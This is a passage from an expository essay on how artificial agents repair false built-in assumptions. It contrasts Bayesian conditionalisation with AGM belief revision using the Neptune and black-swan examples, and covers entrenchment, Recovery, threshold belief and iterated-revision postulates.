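# How artificial agents repair false assumptions, and how this differs from Bayesian updating

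## What Bayesian updating can correct and what it cannot

Belief repair means replacing a false assumption that an agent has relied on from the start, after observations contradict it. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a bank's network of cash machines. Every agent starts with a priori assumptions that determine what it considers possible. In an artificial agent, someone usually writes these in before the agent observes anything. If one of them is false, the agent may observe something it had ruled out, and adding another detail to its existing beliefs will not help.

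Most theories of learning describe the filling in of details. The standard one is Bayesian epistemology, which goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763. It treats beliefs as probabilities. The agent has a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and it spreads a total probability of 1 over them. The probabilities it holds before a given piece of evidence arrives are its prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis H is the probability that the evidence E would turn up if H were true, written P(E | H). When the agent learns E, it replaces its old probability for H with its old probability for H given E:

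P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this rule, called conditionalisation, into two steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The scaling preserves ratios, so if the agent thought one possibility twice as probable as another, and both include E, it still thinks so afterwards.

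### How much the rule can repair: Neptune

Bayesian updating can overturn many assumptions, including some that seem to be background facts. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that the planet strayed from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravitation. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the irregularities, and observers found Neptune a year later. Gershman (2018) uses the episode in *How to never be wrong* to introduce a Bayesian account of how people protect their theories.

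The prediction for Uranus rested on Newton's law and on the assumption that the solar system held no further planet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Newton's law has a prior of 0.9, "no further planet" has a prior of 0.7, and the two are independent. The likelihood of the odd orbit is 0.001 if both hold, 0.5 if Newton's law holds and there is another planet, and 0.05 if Newton's law fails, with or without another planet.

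| Newton's law | No further planet | Prior | Likelihood of the odd orbit | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.00063 | 0.004 |
| true | false | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.13500 | 0.960 |
| false | true | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.00350 | 0.025 |
| false | false | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00150 | 0.011 |

The products sum to 0.14063, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability of Newton's law rises from 0.9 to about 0.96. The probability of "no further planet" falls from 0.7 to about 0.03, so the agent has rejected this false assumption using only arithmetic.

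Newton's law becomes more probable after a Newtonian prediction fails because 0.5 is much larger than 0.05, which reflects the judgement that a hidden planet would explain this orbit much better than the failure of Newton's law would. If the 0.05 were raised to 0.5, the probability of Newton's law would drop to about 0.73 instead. The probability of "no further planet" would still fall far more, to about 0.19.

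Now change one number. Let the agent be certain that there is no further planet, so that this premise has probability 1. Two rows of the table disappear. What remains is Newton's law with 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, against its failure with 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and Newton's share of the total is about 0.15. The agent has followed the rule without a slip and has all but abandoned a sound law, because certainty in a false premise left the blame nowhere else to go. (Newton's law is not exactly true either, but the trouble with Uranus lay in the number of planets.)

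Further evidence does not correct this agent's error. Suppose an observer points a telescope at the calculated spot and reports a planet. Let the probability of that report be 0.8 if Newton's law holds and the planet exists, and 0.001 otherwise, since a stray object might be there by chance. The agent that is certain of "no further planet" multiplies the probabilities in both of its remaining rows by 0.001. Their ratio does not change, so the agent still gives Newton's law a probability of 0.15, even though the observer has seen Neptune.

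Suppose an agent initially assigns "no further planet" a probability of 0.999 instead of 1. After the odd orbit, its probability for Newton's law falls to about 0.21, nearly as low as it would with a starting value of 1. After the telescope report, its probability for Newton's law rises to about 0.99, and its probability for "no further planet" falls to about 0.02. Starting at 0.999 instead of 1 therefore makes little difference after the first observation but a large one after the second.

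### Which premise failed

In 1906, the French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also relies on assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

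Duhem made this claim about physics, and in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all beliefs, including those of logic and mathematics. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but then sees none, can give up that belief. They can also conclude that they were wrong about what brick looks like or which street they are on, or that they were hallucinating. Quine did not think these responses were equally sensible, but each would make the person's beliefs fit the experience again. Philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

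Duhem hoped that scientists' good sense would settle such cases, but the history of Mercury gives little support to that. Mercury's orbit also departed from the Newtonian prediction, and Le Verrier tried the method that had worked for Uranus, postulating a planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it did not. The anomaly remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's law.

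The Bayesian answer to Duhem and Quine is to divide the blame in proportion, as the table did. Gershman calls the theory under test the central hypothesis, h, and calls a supporting assumption such as "no further planet" an auxiliary hypothesis, a. Suppose the data d do nothing except refute the combination of h and a, and every other combination predicts d with probability 1. Then, by a formula Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens,

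P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

With priors of 0.9 for Newton's law and 0.7 for "no further planet", the formula gives Newton's law a probability of 0.73, the same as when the failure of Newton's law predicts the orbit as well as a new planet does. The formula always lowers the probability of the central hypothesis h. The drop is small when h has a high prior and the auxiliary a has a modest one, so a well-supported theory keeps most of its probability and its auxiliaries lose more of theirs. When the auxiliary is nearly certain given h, so that P(a | h) approaches 1, the probability of h falls towards zero.

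Gershman concludes from this that people can resist contrary evidence without wishful thinking. A reasoner who follows the rules of probability will be stubborn if they have a strong prior and auxiliaries that fit the anomaly. The argument depends on what Gershman calls the consistency assumption, that the only alternative auxiliaries with any probability are ones that predict the data almost perfectly. Some experiments suggest that people do think this way. For example, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that a hidden second cause was blocking it, rather than attributing the failures to chance. Gershman leaves aside whether people ought to reason like this.

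That question matters to anyone designing an agent, because the same arithmetic supports Vulcan as strongly as Neptune. If Mercury replaces Uranus and the numbers stay the same, the agent becomes 96 per cent confident of Newton's law and looks for a planet that does not exist. The weak point is the figure of 0.05 for "Newton's law fails". Before 1915 nobody had a worked-out rival theory from which to calculate the probability of Mercury's orbit, so any such figure was a guess about theories nobody had yet written down.

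### Zero, one and the missing hypothesis

Conditionalisation cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. If P(H) is 0, the numerator in the formula, P(E | H) × P(H), is also 0, so the new probability is 0 whatever the evidence. If P(H) is 1, the negation of H has probability 0 and stays at 0, so H stays at 1.

Sometimes, though, an agent should stop being certain of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology retells a case from Frank Arntzenius. Guardians toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memory on arrival with a false memory of the mountains. She knows all this. The coin sends her through the mountains, and on the way she is certain of where she is. Once she arrives, she would have the same memory whichever way she had come, so her credence that she came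 through the mountains should drop from 1 to 0.5. Conditionalisation does not allow this drop. William Harper and Isaac Levi proposed rules for changing certainties in the 1970s and 1980. The axioms behind their rules are now called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published their theory of belief change in 1985.

A softer version of the Bayesian rule does not escape the limit. Richard Jeffrey generalised conditionalisation to evidence that is itself uncertain, such as a glance at a dark sky that makes a gambler more confident of a muddy racecourse without making it certain. If the glance raises E to some value q, then

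P_new(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not-E) × (1 − q).

A hypothesis with prior 0 contributes 0 to both terms, so it remains at 0.

Evidence can also have probability 0, and conditionalisation is then undefined because the formula divides by P(E). If the agent that was certain of "no further planet" had also been certain that a telescope never shows an object that is not there, the sighting of Neptune would have had probability 0 in both of its remaining rows. The agent could not then have used conditionalisation to work out what to believe next.

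A probability conditional on a zero-probability event can sometimes be defined. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin has some bias between 0 and 1 and spreads its probability evenly over that range. Each exact bias then has probability 0, including the one that makes the coin fair. It still makes sense to say that heads has probability 0.5 given that the coin is fair. Mathematicians have several ways to define such probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov's method approaches the zero-probability event through a series of ever narrower events that have positive probability, in this case intervals around 0.5. Rescorla proves in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that in many such cases Kolmogorov's method is the only one that protects the agent from a certain kind of guaranteed loss.

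The method does little to repair a false assumption. In the table of four possibilities, any narrowing series of events reaches the excluded rows after a few steps. Those rows have probability exactly 0, and there are no nearby events to approximate them with. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi instead treated conditional probabilities as basic, so an agent can hold an opinion about what follows if there is another planet while giving its existence probability 0. This works, but somebody has to supply that opinion before the surprise arrives.

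Bayesian updating cannot add a hypothesis that is missing from an agent's list of possibilities. The agent assigns probabilities only to sets of listed possibilities, so a missing hypothesis does not even have a probability of zero, and adding it takes a separate rule.

### The Bayesian reply, and its price

Bayesians reply that an agent should consider every possibility and never assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that could be otherwise. Philosophers call the ban on zeros regularity. The agent that assigned 0.999 shows why this rule is appealing, since its remaining doubt of one in a thousand was enough for the telescope observations to correct its belief.

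Regularity requires every possibility to have a probability above 0, but conditionalising on E gives not-E a probability of 0. Conditionalising therefore violates regularity every time the agent learns something, unless Jeffrey's version of the rule replaces it. An agent with a continuous prior over a coin's unknown bias also violates regularity, because it gives probability 0 to every exact bias, though nothing seems wrong with its beliefs. Some defenders of regularity respond by assigning these possibilities infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than any positive real number.

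The length of the list is the more practical difficulty. An agent that treats *n* of its yes-or-no assumptions as open has 2^*n* combinations to consider. Thirty assumptions give about a billion combinations, and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A designer can shrink the problem by declaring some assumptions independent of others, as in the Neptune table, but that independence is another assumption supplied from outside, and it may also be false.

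Engineers face a practical limit on how many possibilities a model can include. *The Role of A Priori Belief in the Design and Analysis* (Cignarale, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) discusses distributed systems, which are networks of computers that run separate programs and exchange messages. Some of the computers may be faulty, and a faulty one may do anything. Logicians represent what each computer knows with a Kripke model, which consists of a set of possible worlds and, for each computer, a relation specifying which worlds it considers possible from each world. According to the paper, a model that covered every possible faulty behaviour would be too vast to be useful.

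The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes one way to accept the idealisation, which is to view Bayesian methods as designed mainly for a narrower task. In this task, scientists state some hypotheses, collect data, and then have a program simulate an ideal reasoner to draw the inference. This fairly describes much successful statistics, but it also means that the hypotheses come from people outside the program.

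### Why not simply break the rule?

If conditionalisation locks in certainties, an agent could just stop conditionalising whenever the results look bad. Bayesians object with an argument about bets.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. An agent that assigns probability 0.75 to a statement and 0.30 to its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105, receives $100, and loses $5 whether or not the statement is true.

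A series of bets placed over time can guarantee a loss for an agent that does not conditionalise. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which the loss is 2 cents. The agent gives E probability 0.2 and S probability 0.5 given E, but is disposed to move to 0.6 for S on learning E. A bookmaker who knows this sells the agent a bet for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if E is true. The bookmaker also buys a bet from the agent for 50 cents that pays $1 if S is true and is void unless E is true. If E is false, the second bet is void and the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the first. If E is true, the bookmaker sells the bet on S back to the agent for 60 cents. The agent then gains 8 cents on the first bet and loses 10 cents by selling and rebuying the second, so it loses 2 cents overall whether or not S is true.

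An agent is dynamically consistent if, after learning something, it makes the choice it had planned to make on learning it. This agent was inconsistent because it planned to value the bet on S at 50 cents if E came true, then valued it at 60 cents when E did. An agent that repairs a false belief can depart from its plan by even more. The agent that was certain of "no further planet" planned to give Newton's law a probability of 0.15 if Uranus strayed. If Uranus strays and the agent instead gives up its certainty and assigns the law 0.96, it has made the right correction, but a bookmaker who foresaw the change could have profited from it.

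The betting argument against repair is strongest when the agent knew its own repair rule in advance and let others know it, and weakest when the agent never conceived of the evidence it received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a "sure loss" is a loss only if somebody places and settles the bets. The agent can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would give it a sure gain. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, shows that the case for conditionalising also requires that if the agent might learn E, it could not instead have learned something else compatible with E. The best-known arguments support only the rule that an agent with a plan for responding to E should plan to conditionalise, and an agent can have no plan for evidence it never conceived of.

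### Assumptions as claims about what is possible

Philosophers traditionally understood a priori knowledge as knowledge independent of experience, and many took it to be necessary and beyond correction. On that understanding, an assumption that turns out false was never a priori. Tahko (2007), in *A New Definition of A Priori Knowledge*, proposes an account that fits agents better, in which a priori claims are about what is possible. Careful reasoning can establish that something is possible, but observation, which is also fallible, has to settle whether it is actual. Tahko's main example is Euclid's geometry, which describes a way space could be. Physics found that space is not quite like that, but on Tahko's account the geometry is still a priori as a description of a possible space, though not of the actual one.

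A priori and a posteriori knowledge build on each other, a process that Tahko (2011), in *A Priori and A Posteriori*, calls bootstrapping. Someone whose car will not start reasons out what could be wrong (a flat battery, an empty tank, an electrical fault) and checks each possibility in turn. Possibilities that survive the checks become part of the established framework, which is used to work out the next set. Newton built on Galileo's tested results, astronomers used Newton's law to find Neptune, and the orbit of Mercury led physicists to look for a new proposal. Tahko compares the framework to a tree in which any branch may prove rotten, however long it has borne weight. For example, the chemists who explained burning by a substance called phlogiston had a consistent theory that seemed to fit all their data until Lavoisier discovered oxygen.

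One can object that this is only hypothesis testing, and Tahko largely concedes the resemblance. A more serious difficulty is how to prune the tree of possibilities. Tahko refuses to list everything conceivable, because the tree would become unmanageable, and argues that science could make no progress unless reasoning could rule out impossible branches. That may hold for science as a whole over centuries, but a single agent that has pruned the true branch gets no signal that it did so. It sees only anomalies, which it attributes to one or more of the remaining branches.

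Cignarale, Tahko and colleagues find the same problem in distributed systems. The designer fixes the set of states that each machine will treat as possible, for instance by assuming that every message arrives within a certain time. If the network is slower than that and a message arrives late, a correctly working machine cannot conclude that the time limit was wrong. It concludes instead that some machine, possibly itself, is faulty. The time limit plays the same role here as "no further planet" in the Uranus calculation, and the healthy machine plays the role of Newton's law.

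In the account given by Cignarale and colleagues, a designer who sees the running system reach a mistaken verdict enlarges the set of states that the machines treat as possible, then restarts them with the new assumptions. The machines gather knowledge as they run but cannot revise the assumptions they started with. Cignarale and colleagues leave for later work the systems that can revise their own assumptions while running, where the distinction between what the agent assumed and what it learned becomes less clear.

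## A black swan: choosing which premise to give up

Peter Gärdenfors, the Swedish philosopher who is the G in AGM, illustrates the problem of belief change with a bird caught in a trap. An agent believes four things:

- Swan: the bird in the trap is a swan.
- Origin: the bird comes from Sweden.
- Geography: Sweden is part of Europe.
- Colour rule: all European swans are white.

It follows that the bird is white, but the agent looks into the trap and sees a black bird. At least one premise is false, and the observation does not show which. This is a Duhem–Quine problem small enough to work through by hand. A Bayesian agent that held all four premises with probability 1 could not update on the observation, because it would have given a black bird probability 0. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson designed their theory for this situation.

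### What logic leaves open

A natural first idea is to keep as many of the old premises as the black bird allows. Dropping any one of them is enough, so there are four ways to do it:

- keep swan, origin and geography, and drop the colour rule;
- keep swan, origin and the colour rule, and drop geography;
- keep swan, geography and the colour rule, and drop origin;
- keep origin, geography and the colour rule, and drop swan.

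These are the maximal subsets of the old premises that are consistent with a black bird. Restoring the missing premise to any of them would again imply that the bird is white. There is no logical reason to prefer one subset to another, but people would keep the premise that Sweden is in Europe because they know some geography.

The agent might also be wrong about several premises at once. Four premises have sixteen combinations of true and false, and the black bird rules out only the one in which all four are true, leaving fifteen.

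Counting changes does not determine which premise to give up either. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes Dalal's method, which measures the distance between two complete descriptions of the world by counting the basic statements on which they differ. This method gives a four-way tie for the bird, so the agent concludes that exactly one premise is false but cannot tell which.

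### The AGM account

The theory grew out of Gärdenfors's work on conditional sentences and out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes, where repealing one rule may require repealing others that imply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model the three developed together and its offshoots still form the core of the field.

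AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set of sentences K closed under logical consequence, so K contains everything that follows from its members. No real agent draws every consequence of what it believes, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed.

A belief base is a set of sentences without this closure, such as the list of four premises. Two agents with the same beliefs can react differently to news if their belief bases differ. In the Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that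 the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

AGM has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that follows from it together with K, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and whatever else must go so that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, accepts p and keeps the result consistent. The Levi identity defines revision from the other two:

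K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

On seeing the black bird, the agent first stops believing that the bird is white and then adds that it is black. The order matters when the agent's belief set is closed under logical consequence. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an agent that added "black" first would believe everything, and no later contraction could recover its earlier beliefs. An agent that uses a belief base avoids this problem and can take the steps in either order.

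Eight postulates state what a rational revision must satisfy:

1. Closure: the agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs.
2. Success: the agent believes the new information p.
3. Inclusion: the agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and p together.
4. Vacuity: if p is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent adds p and gives up nothing.
5. Consistency: the new beliefs are consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
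6. Extensionality: logically equivalent inputs have the same effect, so wording does not matter.
7. Superexpansion: learning "p and q" gives the agent no beliefs beyond those it would get by revising by p and then adding q.
8. Subexpansion: if the agent could revise by p and still regard q as possible, then learning "p and q" gives it everything it would get by revising by p and adding q.

None of these postulates determines which premise to give up. In the swan case, the agent may end up considering any non-empty group of the fifteen remaining combinations possible, which makes 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 permissible outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the postulates even allow an agent to respond to any contradiction by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its consequences. Such an agent would stop believing that Paris is in France after seeing a black bird.

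The 1985 paper's main construction, partial meet contraction, narrows this down. To remove p, the agent lists the maximal subsets of K that do not imply p, called remainders. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the sentences they all share. For the base of four premises, the remainders are the four sets listed earlier. Selecting only the third removes "from Sweden". Selecting the first and third removes the colour rule and "from Sweden", leaving the agent sure only that the bird is a swan and that Sweden is in Europe.

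Both extremes work badly. An agent that selects every remainder ends up with the forgetful policy. An agent that always selects exactly one remainder of a closed belief set ends up believing too much, because that remainder adds only one fully detailed possibility to those the agent already allowed. Once the agent accepts that the swan is black, only the added possibility is left, so the agent acquires an opinion about tomorrow's weather even if it had none before.

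Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six basic postulates for contraction. The Levi identity turns these contractions into exactly the revisions that satisfy the first six postulates above. For a revision to satisfy all eight, the selection function must choose among remainders according to a transitive preference.

### Entrenchment

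Gärdenfors proposed that such preferences come from entrenchment. When beliefs conflict, the agent gives up the ones that matter least to its inquiries. A law of nature usually explains more than a single fact does, so the agent should usually keep the law.

Suppose the four premises have these weights: 3 for swan, 1 for origin, 9 for geography and 2 for the colour rule. A world specifies which premises are true and what colour the bird is, and its rank is the sum of the weights of its false premises. The world in which all four premises are true and the bird is white has rank 0. Among the worlds with a black bird, the lowest-ranked is the one in which only the origin is false, at rank 1. The next has only the colour rule false, at rank 2. The agent moves to the lowest-ranked world that fits what it saw, so it concludes that the bird is a swan from somewhere other than Sweden.

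The entrenchment of a belief is then the rank of the lowest-ranked world in which it is false. This gives the ordering the properties that Gärdenfors required. A consequence of a belief is at least as entrenched as the belief, since an agent cannot keep the belief while giving up the consequence. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker part. Sentences the agent does not believe are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top. Under the resulting rule, as stated in *Belief Revision I* (Huber, 2013), the agent keeps every old belief that is more entrenched than the negation of the new information, adds the new information, and draws the consequences. Here the new information contradicts "The bird is white", which has entrenchment 1. Swan, geography and the colour rule are all more entrenched than that, so the agent keeps them. "From Sweden" is not, so the agent gives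 it up.

The weights determine which premise the agent gives up. If the agent had a good reason to trust the label on the trap, and the bird's origin had a weight of 4 instead of 1, the same black bird would have made it give up the colour rule. AGM also doesn't distinguish an a priori assumption from a belief the agent acquired this morning, so a built-in premise is simply one with a high weight. This is an advantage over a probability of 1, because the agent can give up even geography, with its weight of 9, if every alternative has a higher weight. But someone has to supply the weights, and Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, complain that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts. They add that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, and that the approximations engineers use instead may lose the guarantees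 that made the theory attractive.

Pollock and Gillies raise a more fundamental objection in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. They argue that a rule for revising beliefs must consider the arguments that support those beliefs, not just the beliefs and their logical relations.

### Should giving up a belief be reversible?

The most disputed postulate about contraction is Recovery. It requires that an agent that gives up p and then simply adds p again get all its old beliefs back. This seems right for someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket and then believes it again.

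Recovery seems wrong in another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend explains that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was a novel.

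The trouble comes from logical closure. Because the reader believed that Cleopatra had a son, the belief set also contained "if she had a child, she had a son". That conditional can never help to prove that she had a child, so a contraction that removes as little as possible keeps it. Once the reader accepts that she had a child, it follows from the conditional that she had a son.

One reply is to work with belief bases. If the reader's base contains only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", the conditional is merely derived from them and is lost when they are removed. Recovery then fails, as it should. Another reply is that the example leaves out what the reader learned. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, report Robert Stalnaker's view that many supposed counterexamples to AGM omit information about where the agent's beliefs came from. The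 friend discredited the whole book, not just the claim that she had a child, so a reader who represents the book as a source can discard the conditional too.

Defenders of recovery can also point to problems with the alternatives. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, in which the agent drops every belief that is no more entrenched than the one it is removing. This does not satisfy recovery, but it can make an agent give up unrelated beliefs. If someone believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other. Finding a plausible contraction for closed belief sets that violates recovery is still an open problem.

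The dispute does not affect the final result for the swan. Suppose the agent has stopped believing that the bird is white but has not yet added that it is black. AGM contraction leaves open the original world and the world with a black bird from outside Sweden. Severe withdrawal also leaves open the world with a white bird from outside Sweden, which has rank 1 too. If someone now tells the agent that the bird is white after all, the agent regains the belief that it is from Sweden under AGM contraction but not under severe withdrawal. If the agent instead adds "black", both methods leave the same single world.

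### Must the agent believe its eyes?

The success postulate requires the agent to accept every new input. Cameras fail and witnesses lie, so an agent that follows this postulate will sometimes give up good beliefs to accommodate bad data. If the input contradicts itself, the agent ends up believing every sentence in its language.

Several variants don't require the agent to accept every input. In semi-revision, the agent accepts an input that conflicts with its beliefs only if the input has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of the input, for instance that the bird is dark, without accepting that it is black. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent protects a core set of beliefs and rejects any input inconsistent with them.

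A protected core is risky because it may contain a false belief. In the Neptune example, an agent with "no further planet" in its core would permanently reject the telescope report, leaving it as stuck as the Bayesian agent that gave this premise probability 1. Semi-revision is safer because enough evidence can outweigh any particular belief, but it requires a value for accepting each input as well as for keeping each belief.

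A defender of Success can say that AGM applies only after the agent has decided what to accept. The designer can enter "the camera reports a black bird" instead of "the bird is black", and make the camera's reliability a fifth premise with its own penalty for giving it up. The agent then accepts the report and chooses which of the five premises to give up. Pacuit and colleagues adopt a related restriction, considering only situations in which the believer never loses trust in the process that produces the evidence. The agent must still accept the report, but I think this is an improvement because it can now revise a premise about the camera.

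### Where AGM and Bayesian updating agree

When new information is consistent with the old beliefs, Inclusion and Vacuity together mean that revising those beliefs is just adding the information to them. A Bayesian who believes exactly the sentences with probability 1 does the same. Conditionalising on E leaves those sentences at 1 and raises to 1 only what follows from them together with E. Gärdenfors proved that this agent satisfies the first six postulates for every input with positive probability.

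When the information conflicts with such beliefs, the Bayesian formula gives no result, but AGM still produces a new belief set. It can do this because the agent's entrenchment ordering determines in advance what the agent will believe if something it has ruled out happens.

Few people reserve the word "belief" for certainty, though. *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson, 2018) studies an agent that believes whatever has a probability of at least t, a threshold above 1/2 and no higher than 1. On learning E, the agent conditionalises, then believes whatever now reaches t. This method always satisfies Success, Inclusion and Extensionality, but it can violate Closure and Consistency. For example, in a lottery with 100 tickets, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win.

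Shear and Fitelson exclude such cases by requiring the agent's beliefs to be consistent and closed both before and after the change. Only Vacuity can then fail. Suppose an urn holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. An agent with a belief threshold of 0.85 draws one object without looking. Apart from logical truths, its only belief is "the object is not red, or it is a circle", which is true of nine of the ten objects. Then it learns that the object is red. Nothing in its beliefs ruled this out, so an AGM agent would keep the old belief and infer that the object is a circle. The threshold agent gives up the old belief, because its probability has dropped to 2/3.

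The two methods can disagree in this way only if t is strictly between about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, and 1. To see where the lower bound comes from, suppose the agent loses its belief X on learning E, which it neither believed nor ruled out, and let x be the probability of "X and E". P(E) and P(X | E) are both below t, so their product x is below t². The agent also cannot have believed "if E, then not X", because together with X that would have ruled out E. This conditional has probability 1 − x, so 1 − x is below t. The two inequalities give 1 − t < t², which holds only when t is above about 0.618. Shear and Fitelson conclude that the threshold method satisfies all six basic postulates when t is at or below this bound, and it also satisfies them at t = 1.

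When the methods disagree over consistent input, the AGM agent believes everything the threshold agent believes, and more. Shear and Fitelson therefore call AGM the riskier policy. To make this precise, they give a true belief a value r and a false one a penalty w, so the best threshold is w / (r + w). If that threshold is below 1, the methods are guaranteed to agree only when w is at most about 1.6 times r. If a false belief is ten times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is about 0.91, and the agent may do better to drop a belief that AGM would keep.

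The urn seems to me a fair objection to Vacuity, since a red object really is weak evidence against the old belief.

 The objection has less force for beliefs the agent uses as fixed premises, which it cannot reweigh every time something mildly unfavourable turns up.

### Deriving AGM from probabilities

Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, reconciles the two theories by changing the numbers. To let an agent give up a certainty, Hansson allows infinitesimal probabilities and counts as a full belief anything whose probability is 1 or infinitesimally below it. On learning a, the agent applies Jeffrey's rule with an infinitesimal remainder of doubt δ:

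P_new(d) = (1 − δ) × P(d | a) + δ × P(d | not-a).

If a already has probability 0 or 1, nothing changes. The remainder δ stores what the agent would believe if a were false.

For the swan, let ε be an infinitesimal, and let each premise be false with probability ε raised to its cost: ε for the origin, ε² for the colour rule, ε³ for swan and ε⁹ for geography. We assume that the premises are independent and that a bird is equally likely to be black or white if any premise is false. Before looking, the agent fully believes all four premises. The probability of a black bird is about ε/2, almost all of it from the case where the origin is false. After seeing a black bird, the agent is therefore infinitesimally close to certain that the bird is not from Sweden, and it still fully believes the other three premises. This is the same result as with the costs.

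Hansson proves that this holds generally. If the probabilities are regular, meaning that only contradictions have probability 0, the agent's full beliefs change exactly as in an AGM revision, except that the agent ignores a contradictory input, whereas AGM would have it believe everything. So AGM can be seen as the part of a Bayesian theory that describes full beliefs. A designer must still rank the infinitesimals by size, and this ranking is the entrenchment ordering in another form. Hansson does not suggest that people assign infinitesimal probabilities to anything.

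### A second surprise

The agent now believes it has caught a black swan from outside Sweden. Then it finds a ring on the bird's leg that proves the bird is Swedish. If the agent keeps its original ranks and treats both the colour and the origin as settled, the remaining world with the lowest rank, 2, is the one in which only the colour rule is false, so the agent gives up its generalisation about European swans.

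AGM alone does not justify this reasoning. Huber explains that the agent starts with a belief set and an entrenchment ordering for it, but revision yields only a new belief set, without an ordering for the new beliefs. Postulates 7 and 8 constrain a second revision when the new input is consistent with the result of the first, but Pacuit and colleagues note that they impose no constraint when it is inconsistent. The agent believes that the bird is not from Sweden, so these postulates do not constrain how it responds to the ring. Fifteen worlds contain a bird from Sweden, and AGM again permits any non-empty group of them, so the agent could conclude that the bird is a goose.

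Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. For an agent that learns p and then q, they require the following:

1. If q implies p, the agent ends up as if it had learned only q.
2. If q implies not-p, the agent also ends up as if it had learned only q.
3. If learning q alone would have made the agent believe p, it still believes p after learning p and then q.
4. If learning q alone would not have made the agent reject p, it does not reject p after learning p and then q.

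In terms of worlds, an agent that learns p must keep the order among the p-worlds and the order among the worlds where p is false, and no p-world may move down relative to a world where p is false. With the original costs, these constraints reduce the 32,767 outcomes after the ring to three. The agent may drop the colour rule, decide that the bird was white after all and restore all four premises, or leave open which of these is right.

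Published methods that satisfy all four postulates differ on this point. Craig Boutilier's natural revision moves only the most plausible black-bird world to the front and keeps the rest in their old order. When the ring rules that world out, the most plausible remaining world is the original one, so the agent concludes that it never saw a black bird. Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision moves every black-bird world ahead of every white-bird world, so the agent drops the colour rule instead. Natural revision looks like a poor way to treat an observation, and a general result supports that impression. Aravanis reports work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showing that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can find the truth wherever any learning method could, while natural revision, also called minimal revision, in general cannot. Aravanis uses lexicographic revision to model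 the training of neural networks with binary inputs and outputs.

### Ranks that survive the revision

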